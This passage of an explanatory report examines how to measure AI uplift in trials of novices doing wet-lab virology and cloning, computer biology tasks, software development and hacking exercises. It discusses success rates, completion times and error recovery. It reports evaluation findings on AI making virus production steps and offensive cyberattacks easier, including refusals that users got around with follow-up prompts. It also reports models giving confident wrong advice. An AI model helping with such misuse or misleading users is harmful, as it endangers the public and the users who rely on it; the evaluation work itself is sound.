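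This model comes close to measuring difficulty reduction directly. Someone who almost finished counts for more than someone who never started, so the floor effect distorts the result less. But the model assumes that AI helps equally at every step, and its single factor for the whole task would hide differences between steps. In cloning, the AI group led until the final step and then fell behind, which is what would happen if AI helped people to begin but not to finish.

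How to interpret the result also depends on what counted as a step. In each task, participants completed the first step by reporting that they had started. In three of the four tasks, they completed the second by requesting materials, even if the materials were wrong. An AI system could move people through both steps just by making them more confident. That would still matter outside a trial if many people never start, but it is different from helping them do the work.

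Small changes in how progress is defined can also change the result. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered a milestone for each task, short of full success. In virus production, ten people in each group reached it. The later analysis used a lower standard at about the same point in the task, and the AI group did better. People could also succeed without reaching the milestone. In the AI group, 14 people met the final standard for virus production, so at least four of them had not reached it. Active Site's own summary of the trial divides the tasks differently and reports that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps.

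### The case for counting success

Given these difficulties, there is a good argument for keeping success as the primary endpoint, because a half-finished virus can't infect anyone. Active Site chose completion of all three core tasks as its main measure because someone who fails at any one of them fails to build a virus. If AI made the work easier, so that thousands of people got a little further but none of them finished, it would not have made the world more dangerous.

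Researchers can also commit to success as their main measure in advance. Hong and colleagues registered their primary endpoint before participants began work, whereas several of the findings that favour AI came from exploratory analyses. They had planned to compare completion times, but not as a main test. They added the pooled estimate because so few people had succeeded.

The researchers also did not correct for testing several secondary outcomes, because they considered each task a distinct skill and a correction too strict. This is defensible, but it makes the findings weaker evidence. A Bonferroni correction for the four secondary endpoints would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the result for cell culture success did not meet even the 0.05 threshold. The six-day saving had a P value of 0.02, but it was one of six comparisons of time, and the same correction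 would require a value below about 0.008. The results for success and time at cell culture also come from the same people doing the same task, so they are not independent evidence that AI helped.

Success is also harder to reinterpret than time, progress or effort. A sample either meets the standard or doesn't, and a scientist can check this without knowing who produced it. To compare times, researchers need a rule for people who never finish. To compare progress, they must decide where one step ends and the next begins. To compare effort, they have to rely on what participants tell them.

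Even a success rate involves some judgement. After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for virus production because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original one. They did this before learning which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen a standard to suit one group. They took the same precaution when they replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. Keeping researchers unaware of who is in which group can therefore protect a trial when they have to change its plan.

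A success rate is also easier to connect to a decision about risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made success five times as likely. It would be harder to say how much more likely an outbreak becomes when beginners learn to grow cells six days sooner.

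Hong and colleagues reply that counting only success and failure hides partial progress, and that this is a serious limitation when few people finish. Someone who has reached a late step may be more likely to succeed eventually than someone stuck at the beginning. The trial stopped after eight weeks, but a determined person could keep working beyond that.

The study recorded both milestones and final success, which allows a partial test of this argument. If an early lead usually turns into a later one, the group that reached more milestones should also have had more successes.

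| Task | Reached milestone, with AI | Reached milestone, internet only | Succeeded, with AI | Succeeded, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 75.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 28.6% | 23.7% | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 13.0% | 13.2% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| RNA measurement | 18.2% | 9.2% | 10.4% | 6.6% |

This happened with cell culture and RNA measurement. In cloning, the AI group was ahead at the milestone but behind at the end. In virus production, the groups were level at the milestone and the AI group finished ahead. Outside cell culture the numbers are small, so chance could explain any of these patterns. The patterns also do not establish that people who get further in eight weeks would go on to finish. Whether they would probably depends on what is stopping them. More time helps someone who needs practice, but it may not help someone who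 keeps ordering the wrong materials on a model's advice.

The claim that success is the measure closest to harm also needs qualification. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The researchers also simplified some of the work, and participants did not have to use the product of one task in the next. Even the primary endpoint is therefore a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters, which the trial cannot observe. It is closer to that outcome than early progress is, but much noisier when only nine of 153 people succeed. Researchers could answer much of the objection to measuring progress by defining the steps before the next trial begins.

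### Why novices gained more at a computer

Novices gained far more from AI in a trial of computer-based biology tasks than in the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues, from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ran the computer-based trial. Participants in both trials used models from around mid-2025, and several models were available in both, so newer AI cannot explain the difference.

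The trial had 57 participants in two groups. The 47 with backgrounds in science or engineering could program, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to work on long coding problems with or without AI. The other ten, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, psychology or film, answered shorter questions and alternated between having AI and having only the internet. Alternating compares people with themselves, which removes differences in ability, but it is not random assignment.

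After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is best read as an odds ratio. The average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on a virology troubleshooting test and from 16.7% to 77.8% on one coding problem.

An accuracy of 5% is as low as the success rate in the laboratory, but the researchers could detect an effect here for two reasons. First, the effect was much larger. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 5% to 17% takes about 112 results in each condition. Second, short questions produce results quickly. The ten people who alternated worked through about 200 questions, most of which two people answered, while each person in the laboratory produced a single primary result in eight weeks. Because answers from the same person are not independent, they provide less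 information than the same number of answers from different people, but still far more than one answer from each of the ten.

Zhang and colleagues also had floor effects. Nobody in either group scored anything on one of the coding problems, so we can't tell from the scores whether AI made that problem easier. For questions with several correct options, the researchers also counted how many changes would turn a participant's answer into the right one. People with AI were closer to the right answer at every checkpoint, which shows that partial credit can add information in computer tasks as well as laboratory ones.

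Another weakness of success rates is that they depend on the time allowed. In the same study, novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests where the comparison was possible. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices were allowed at least 90. The result shows what novices can do with AI and plenty of time, but not that they had become as capable as experts.

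The most important difference between the trials is probably what participants had to produce. About 80% of those with AI in the computer trial asked a model for the answer directly, which was enough if the model answered correctly. In the laboratory trial, participants who got a correct answer still had to carry out the work and notice when it was going wrong. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. Heavier AI users in the laboratory were not clearly more successful than lighter users.

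People without AI could also get more out of the internet in the laboratory. They had 156 hours to search, and could see from failed experiments when they had misunderstood something. A person with 90 minutes to answer a question had much less time to catch up with AI users and no experiment to learn from. About half of the laboratory participants were studying biological sciences, so they may have needed less help than graduates in English or film.

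One result from the computer trial supports the idea that AI mainly saved people from searching. In a virology problem that took up to 13 hours, participants received the key scientific paper at the start. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper changed the task from searching for information to reading it. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

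They regard it as an open question whether the gains on computer-based tasks carry over to a laboratory. The laboratory trial suggests that much of the advantage disappears for mid-2025 models, but there were too few successes to tell exactly how much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found from transcripts of the trial that wrong advice was part of the problem, and reports that 2026 models advise more accurately. No laboratory trial of novices using those newer models appears to have been published. METR recommends running such trials about every six months, and notes that four new frontier models appeared while the laboratory trial was under way.

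## What does time to completion show?

When nearly everyone finishes a task, the success rate shows little, so time is more useful. Experienced programmers will usually fix a bug with or without AI, so researchers measure how long they take. Time is harder to interpret when many people fail, as beginners do at difficult hacking exercises, because those who fail have no finishing time.

### Averages that leave out people who failed

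Suppose four people would need 3, 6, 9 and 12 hours to finish a task without AI, and AI would cut each time by a third, to 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours. The trial lasts 8 hours. Without AI, only the two fastest finish, and their average time is 4.5 hours. With AI, all four finish, and their average is 5 hours. AI made everyone faster, but the average among finishers rose because it now includes the two slowest people.

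The error can also make a harmful AI system look as if it saves time. If bad advice from the AI made the 6-hour person abandon the task and changed nothing else, the average among finishers would fall from 4.5 hours to 3.

With a cutoff of 8 hours, the restricted mean, which counts everyone, falls from 6.25 hours to 5. This 20% saving understates the true saving of one third, because the calculation treats the people who needed 9 and 12 hours as if they had needed 8. The time by which half of each group has finished falls from 6 hours to 4, which is the right answer here. This measure requires no guess about the slowest people, but it works only if at least half of each group finishes.

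Completion time also means little unless the work meets a standard. In a pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), eight doctoral students repaired security flaws in software, with a 20-minute limit. They took an average of 13.8 minutes with AI and 15.6 without it, but only 50% of the repairs made with AI and 56% of those made without it passed tests of whether the software still worked. Eight people are too few to establish a difference in either measure.

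### Two ways to treat people who stop

Some people stop before the deadline by choice. Instead of censoring them, as if they might have finished later, researchers can count giving up as an outcome that rules out finishing. The share of people who have finished by the end of hour t is then

F(t) = S(0)h(1) + S(1)h(2) + … + S(t − 1)h(t)

where S(u − 1) is the share still working when hour u begins, and h(u) is the chance that someone still working finishes during that hour. People who give up leave S and never return. Statisticians call F the cumulative incidence.

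The table shows three invented groups, each with eight hours. Each hourly rate applies to people still working at the start of that hour.

| | Finish each hour | Give up each hour | Estimated share finishing if researchers censor those who give up | Share who actually finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | 20% | 57% | 31% |
| AI that keeps people going | 10% | 5% | 57% | 49% |
| AI that speeds up the work but discourages people | 15% | 35% | 73% | 30% |

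With censoring, the AI that keeps people going appears to have no effect, although it raises the share who finish from 31% to 49%. The discouraging AI appears to be the most useful, even though slightly fewer people finish with it than with the internet alone.

Censoring could still suit a forecast about a salaried team whose members can't easily quit. For someone working alone and free to stop, the share who actually finish is more relevant. If researchers publish the hourly rates of finishing and giving up separately, readers can calculate either figure, or use a higher rate of giving up for people who aren't paid to stay.

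### METR's trial of experienced developers

The best-known trial with time as its main outcome involved people who nearly always finish their tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

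The researchers randomly assigned tasks instead of people. Each developer listed work the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because developers described the tasks before the flip, they couldn't choose different work to suit the AI. Each developer also worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers affected the comparison less.

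When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. All developers reported how long they worked on each task, including changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The 19% figure corrects for this.

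Nobody had predicted this slowdown. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts for forecasts. They also asked the developers for estimates before and after the work. The last column of the table shows what each figure would mean for a task that takes two hours without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 73 minutes |
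| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 91 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 96 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 143 minutes |

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would be long: their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They were wrong about the effect of AI, which is harder to observe because nobody does the same task both ways. In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing the work by hand.

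Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it seem quicker. People surveyed about how much time AI saves them can be wrong about whether it saves any. Zhang and colleagues collected similar data from novices by timing them and asking how long they would have taken in the other group.

Becker and colleagues looked for flaws that could have produced the slowdown. Developers finished 136 tasks with AI and 110 without it, so they may have abandoned more of the tasks they were to do without AI. But the slowdown was similar among developers who had not accidentally left any tasks out, and the tasks that developers dropped on purpose did not look unusual. Developers might also have done more on each task with AI, and they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take. Yet those who said their AI tasks had grown beyond the original plan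 were slowed down less than the others.

The developers in this trial used early-2025 tools and had little need of help. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. On unfamiliar tasks they often found it useful, and one estimated that it had saved him three hours on a feature he had never used before. The trial is therefore poor evidence that AI slows down beginners, who are the main concern in most trials about misuse.

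### When people won't work without AI

METR began another round in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

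Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but the researchers think AI was probably saving developers time by then, and that their figures understate how much. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. The developers who refused were probably those who expected the most from AI.

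Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. A participant in the first trial also admitted, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, to keeping back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

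A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would reduce eight of them to nine hours and the other two to one hour, saving 26% of the total. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial measures a saving of only 10%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of theirs. The average again leaves out unfinished work, this time in the control condition. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, leaving them out made work without AI look faster than it was. The unfinished tasks also suggest that losing access to AI can make people give up on work they would otherwise have done, though METR did not design the trial to measure that.

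The time measurements had also become less reliable. Developers who used AI agents, which can work for long periods without supervision, often switched to something else while they waited and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

The problem extends beyond programmers. Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners in several fields and concluded that everyday use of AI makes it hard to define a control group and to keep its members from using AI. Researchers can pay participants more, or run a shorter and more intense trial, as METR has considered. But the participants will still be people willing to work without AI, and they may become less and less typical.

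A newer METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares people using two different AI models and has no group working without AI. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make the same AI training script run faster, and the researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

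Because participants could keep improving the script, the researchers could compare how long each group took to reach a given level of performance, instead of relying on the times of people who finished. Participants also could not withhold tasks. However, the pilot measured only one model's advantage over another on a single task. To learn how much Fable 5 helps compared with no AI, researchers would still need someone to do the task without AI.

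### Timed trials of hacking

Few trials have timed people on tasks closer to misuse. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried to break into computer systems set up for the purpose. Half of them could use AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds.

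The exercises formed three attacks, each a chain of questions from the first step to the last. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences were generally not statistically significant.

Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either. If the extra novices who finished with AI were slower than average, the comparison understates how much AI would speed up any one person. But so few people finished that a handful of unusually fast or slow ones could also have produced the gap. The harder chains provide almost no evidence about speed, because there are no times to compare when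 nobody in a group finishes.

Refusals also slowed the AI group somewhat. Half of its members had a model decline to answer, and 40% of those (about a fifth of the group) needed at least three follow-up attempts. An attacker using a model without such restrictions would not have that delay.

Novices benefited most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. A single finishing time can't separate the two, since a person might finish sooner by working faster or by spending less time deciding whether to continue. Recording the time at each question would at least show where people saved time.

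The trial tested chatbots from 2025, and newer systems have made its times obsolete. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, using models available by April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. People in the trial had eight hours, and almost none completed the harder challenges. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had completed the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a simulation of a company's network.

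When an agent can do the whole task, researchers learn little from timing a person with a chatbot. They may learn more by fixing the time and measuring what people achieve. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours to find security weaknesses in a test network. They matched participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent. Experts then scored each weakness from 1 to 8 by severity.

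People with AI found more weaknesses, and found them on more of the network's machines, although someone without AI had the highest score. The same AI working alone for the same time did not get into any of the internal machines. Everyone in this trial had a result, so nobody's time was missing. But the researchers had to decide what counted as a separate weakness, and whether a severe one was worth several minor ones.

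People with AI also tested machines outside the permitted area much more often, which breaks the rules for a professional tester. The same behavior could give defenders more chances to notice a real intruder, which would offset some of the benefit of working faster.

Public contests involve far more people but lack random assignment. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams using AI agents completed challenges at a higher rate than 958 teams without them. Teams had entered as one kind or the other, so the AI teams may have been more skilled or committed. Pogorelec's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports another comparison in which teams with AI were faster but the top human team solved more challenges, so faster teams do not necessarily solve more.

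### When speed makes harm more likely

Speed matters to an intruder whom defenders may discover. Suppose they are equally likely to notice the intrusion on any day, and take D days to do so on average. An intruder who needs T days then has a chance of finishing first of

P = e^(−T/D)

If D is ten days, halving T from ten days to five raises the chance from 37% to 61%, but halving it from two days to one raises the chance only from 82% to 90%. Hacking exercises usually leave out this effect because nobody is defending the system. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks.

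Speed also matters to someone with many possible targets. Halving the time each target takes doubles the number a person can attempt in the same hours. It also doubles the expected number of successes, if each attempt is as likely to work as before. A group that pays its members can also attack targets that were not previously worth the wages.

Time to completion can mean the hours people work, which affect wages, or the total time that passes, which affects the risk of discovery. An agent that runs all night while its user sleeps may save a lot of labour without finishing the attack any sooner. A trial that records only hours worked or only elapsed time can therefore miss the effect that matters.

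Saving time on one step may do little for the whole project. If a step takes up 30% of a project and AI makes it 2.2 times as fast, the project takes only 16% less time. The rest of the work may even slow down. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI increased programmers' productivity, but the firms' output did not increase to match. With AI agents, checking the code had become the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed changes. A criminal group could have the same problem if it broke into systems faster than it could use them.

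Speed matters much less to a patient person with one target, no deadline and little risk of discovery. Saving a week would hardly affect someone prepared to spend two years on a project. Finishing later gives defenders more time to prepare, but a few days would rarely make a difference.

Even then, saving a lot of time could matter if people tend to give up as the months pass. Someone with a 5% chance of quitting each month has a 29% chance of lasting two years and a 54% chance of lasting one. If people quit because of failed attempts instead, the same number will quit a project that takes half as long but involves as many failures.

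## Does AI help people recover from mistakes?

AI can reduce failed attempts by preventing mistakes or by helping people recover from them. A success rate combines these two effects, but they are worth measuring separately because AI doesn't prevent mistakes when its advice is wrong, which is when people most need to recover.

### The stages of recovery

Recovering from a mistake takes four stages, and the chance of completing them all is

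r = n × d × c × t

where n is the chance of noticing the mistake, d is the chance of then finding the cause, c is the chance of correcting it once it is known, and t is the chance of trying again after that. Suppose d is 40% and the other three are 90%. The person recovers 29% of the time. Raising d to 60% increases this to 44%, while making any one of the other stages certain increases it only to 32%. AI that helps people find causes could therefore matter much more than AI that helps with a stage they already manage well.

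| Stage | What researchers can record | How the record can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Time from the mistake to the first sign that the person suspects one | People may notice without writing it down |
| Finding the cause | Whether the cause they name is the real one | Some people fix a problem by starting again and never learn the cause |
| Correcting | Share of errors corrected, and errors carried forward into later work | Researchers have to know about every error, including those nobody reported |
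| Trying again | Time from a failure to the next attempt | A quick retry may repeat the same mistake |

The number of attempts before success reflects every stage at once. Like time to completion, it is missing for people who never succeed. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to recovery. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI typically needed three attempts at cell culture instead of four. AI may have helped them learn from failures, or it may have given them a better plan to begin with. Comparing first attempts with later ones would help separate these explanations, because a better plan should already show in the first attempt.

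The time between attempts is ambiguous. Someone who tries again within an hour may have found the fault immediately, or may not have looked for it. Researchers can tell which if they also record what the person changed.

### Wrong plans in the cloning task

The most detailed evidence on uncorrected mistakes comes from Active Site's laboratory trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published an analysis of participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. They focused on molecular cloning, where only 12 of the 77 participants who had AI succeeded.

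Before doing any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and decide how to join them. They could do this at a computer, so Rodriguez and colleagues expected AI to be particularly useful here.

The original analysis counted these choices as correct if people requested the right materials, even if they also requested wrong ones, so a person who asked for the entire set would have made no mistake. Of the 60 people with AI who asked for materials, it counted 56 as correct, though many of them had requested several pieces and only some of those were right. Since only 12 people succeeded, this coding made it seem that most of the others had failed at the hands-on work.

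The notebooks recorded which pieces people used. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at the last attempt each person made before giving up or running out of time. Of the 60 people, 27 had used the wrong pieces. Another four had used the right pieces but the wrong method, so only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

| Outcome for the 77 people with AI | Original coding | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
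| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong pieces | 4 | 27 |
| Right pieces, wrong method | Not separated | 4 |
| Apparently failed at the hands-on work | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The recount cuts the number of apparent hands-on failures from 44 to 17. Because it uses people's last attempts, it also shows which errors they never corrected. It doesn't show how many people started with the wrong pieces and later switched to the right ones, so it can't be used to calculate the share of errors corrected.

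Participants could check for errors by sending samples for DNA sequencing, which returned results within 24 hours. Finding the cause of an error was probably harder. A failed attempt can look much the same whether the plan was wrong or the person handled the materials badly, and beginners have good reason to suspect their own technique. The chatbot users with the dripping tap had the same problem.

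In the earlier model of quitting, a person with the wrong pieces has no chance of success on any attempt (p = 0). More practice or encouragement would have helped the 27 people succeed only if it led them to reconsider the plan.

The models often gave bad advice in the transcripts, but a wrong plan in a notebook did not necessarily come from a model. Some people may have misunderstood good advice or left out details that the model needed. The evidence that many plans stayed wrong is therefore stronger than the evidence about how many of them came from AI.

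The recount also covers only people with AI. People using the internet alone may have chosen the wrong pieces at least as often, and may have been better or worse at correcting themselves. The two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but this helps little if those rates also include people who requested the right pieces among several wrong ones.

### Why 41% is an upper estimate

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Dividing by the original count of 56 gives 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the success rate for the hands-on step could be as high as 41%, and that the models' mistakes may partly explain the trial's low uplift.

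The true rate is probably below 41%, because the 29 people who found the right plan were probably more careful or able on average, so they may also have been better at the hands-on work. The other 31 never tested their laboratory skills on a plan that could work. The rate among all 60 would be 20% if none of those 31 could have done the laboratory work, and 41% if they were as skilled as the 29.

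The figure is only an approximate maximum, however. Someone who found the right plan in the final week may have had time for only one attempt, and might have succeeded with more practice.

Under the same assumptions, if all 31 had received a workable plan, roughly 12 to 25 of the 77 people with AI would have succeeded (16% to 32%), compared with 18.4% of those without AI. Correct advice might therefore have given the AI group a substantial lead at cloning or made no difference.

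The analysis also supports a view SecureBio already held. In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warned in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience to prevent misuse. (Tacit knowledge is know-how gained through practice.) Mak worked on both pieces. The notebook counts are less open to interpretation than the conclusions drawn from them. They also leave a considerable role for hand skill, since 17 of 29 people failed even with a workable plan.

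### What newer models change

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several important mistakes that the 2025 models had made. In their example, a 2025 model recommends the wrong pieces and the wrong method, while a 2026 model gets both right. The newer models also handled poorly written questions much better. The researchers expect that trials with newer models could find greater uplift.

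These improvements mainly prevent mistakes, since a person who receives the right plan at the start has no planning error to find. It is less clear how well the same models would help someone whose plan is right but whose cells keep dying. To diagnose the problem, a model needs a full account of what the person did, and a novice may leave out the detail that matters because it didn't seem important.

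A photograph could give the AI some of the details a novice leaves out. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded one, and those who uploaded more photographs were not clearly more successful at cell culture. The researchers recorded too little about individual mistakes to establish whether photographs helped people find what caused them.

### Second attempts at Los Alamos

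A small pilot allows a direct but very weak comparison of recovery with and without AI. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. They had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, and anyone who failed could try a second time.

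| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished on the second attempt, among those who failed the first | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

AI users did better on the first attempt, but in each group, half of those who failed recovered. This is consistent with AI preventing mistakes but not helping people recover from them. With so few people, though, one different result would change the comparison. Experts also helped participants who were stuck and gave brief guidance before second attempts, which may have hidden any advantage AI gave in recovery.

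A larger trial would still have a problem, because AI changes who makes mistakes. Suppose that, among 100 people without AI, 40 make a mistake that is easy to fix and 20 make one that is hard to fix. They correct 75% of the easy mistakes and 25% of the hard ones, or 35 of the 60 (58%). In a similar group, AI prevents 30 of the easy mistakes and raises the correction rates to 80% and 30%. This group makes 10 easy mistakes and 20 hard ones, and corrects 14 of the 30 (47%). The overall correction rate falls even though AI helps people correct both kinds of mistake.

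With AI, the share of mistakes corrected falls from 58% to 47%, even though AI made both easy and hard mistakes easier to correct. The share falls because most of the mistakes people still make are hard ones. Counting uncorrected mistakes across the whole group avoids this problem. That count falls from 25 to 16, which correctly shows that AI helped, but it doesn't separate preventing mistakes from recovering from them.

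Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that trials should record the number and type of mistakes at each stage of a task, not only whether people complete it. They recommend letting people attempt each stage even if they failed an earlier one, so that researchers can see where AI helps or misleads them. They also suggest making a task harder with mislabelled samples or missing materials, which people without AI might struggle to diagnose. If people with and without AI were given the same fault, researchers could compare their recovery fairly, because AI could not affect who encountered a fault.

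An earlier version of the pilot gives an example of an error that a single verdict would miss. Volunteers used a model that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that such confident errors can waste hours in a laboratory, and treats knowing how to recover from a slip as a central part of practical skill. The wrong piece of DNA is harder to notice than a missing button, because it looks like any other clear liquid.

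Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and reject formal hypothesis testing for such trials, because people vary so much and the outcomes are hard to measure. Detailed observation is a good way to learn how AI misleads people, but without a comparison large enough to rule out chance, researchers cannot tell whether AI reduces mistakes overall. Observers can also see who is using AI, which could influence what they count as a mistake. Agreeing on the categories beforehand and having someone else classify the records would reduce this risk.

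### Fixing errors that researchers supply

Programming experiments can give everyone the same errors and check the repairs automatically. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which people recruited online repaired short pieces of faulty Python code. Some saw Python's ordinary error messages, while others saw versions that AI had rewritten, either as concise advice on what to do or as a fuller explanation to help them reason about the fault.

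People preferred the AI's messages, but these did not reliably improve the share of errors fixed, the time to fix them or the number of attempts. An error message had already alerted everyone to a problem, so the experiment mainly tested how well people found the cause and corrected it. The AI's help was also limited to text that did not change. A chatbot that could respond to each failed repair might have helped more, and the researchers suggest adapting explanations to a person's progress.

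A program with a security flaw can run normally, with no error message, so someone may wrongly think they have fixed the flaw. To catch this, the pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* ran both hidden security tests and ones that participants could see. Repairs made with AI passed 50% of the security tests, compared with 44% for repairs made without it. People without AI produced two "fake fixes", repairs that only appeared to remove the flaw, and people with AI produced none. With eight participants, these differences are far too small to establish an effect.

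The researchers supplied the errors in both experiments, so the results cover fixing mistakes but not avoiding them. A trial could measure both by asking people to write one program from scratch and repair another with planted faults. Researchers would count the errors people introduced in the first program and measure the share of faults they corrected in the second. Few randomised trials seem to separate the two this way.

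### When people stop checking

AI could raise the success rate while making people worse at noticing errors. Let a be the chance that someone's first plan is right, and r the chance of recovering if it is wrong. The chance of success is then

a + (1 − a)r

Suppose people without AI start with the right plan 20% of the time and recover from half of their mistakes, so 60% succeed. With AI, the first plan is right 70% of the time, but people check less and recover from only 20% of mistakes, so 76% succeed. A trial that counted only successes would show a clear benefit but not the decline in recovery.

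With these recovery rates, AI raises success only if its first plan is right more than half the time. On an obscure step where the first plan is right 30% of the time, 44% of people succeed with AI, compared with 60% without it. Researchers who test only steps that models handle well could overestimate how much AI helps with a whole project.

But the loss on a hard step may not cancel the gains elsewhere. If people using AI have a 76% chance of succeeding at each of five steps and a 44% chance at a sixth, harder step, 11% of them finish the project. Without AI, if the chance is 60% at every step, about 5% finish. Even if the model's plan for the hard step were always wrong, about 5% of people using AI would still finish. So worse error-checking is a poor reason to expect AI to be safe in the hands of someone who means harm.

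There is little direct evidence on whether AI makes people worse at checking for errors. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer, but they did not test this. The 27 people who ended with the wrong pieces fit that explanation, but they might have been just as bad at spotting an error in an online guide or in their own reasoning. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them. They had apparently noticed that the models were less useful than they had expected, though noticing this is easier than working out which advice was wrong.

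In the pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?*, participants said they relied on the AI and trusted its output because they understood little about the databases and security flaws involved. Only people without AI produced fake fixes, even though such trust would be expected to weaken checking. Trusting good advice does little harm, so a test of whether people check the AI's output has to include wrong advice.

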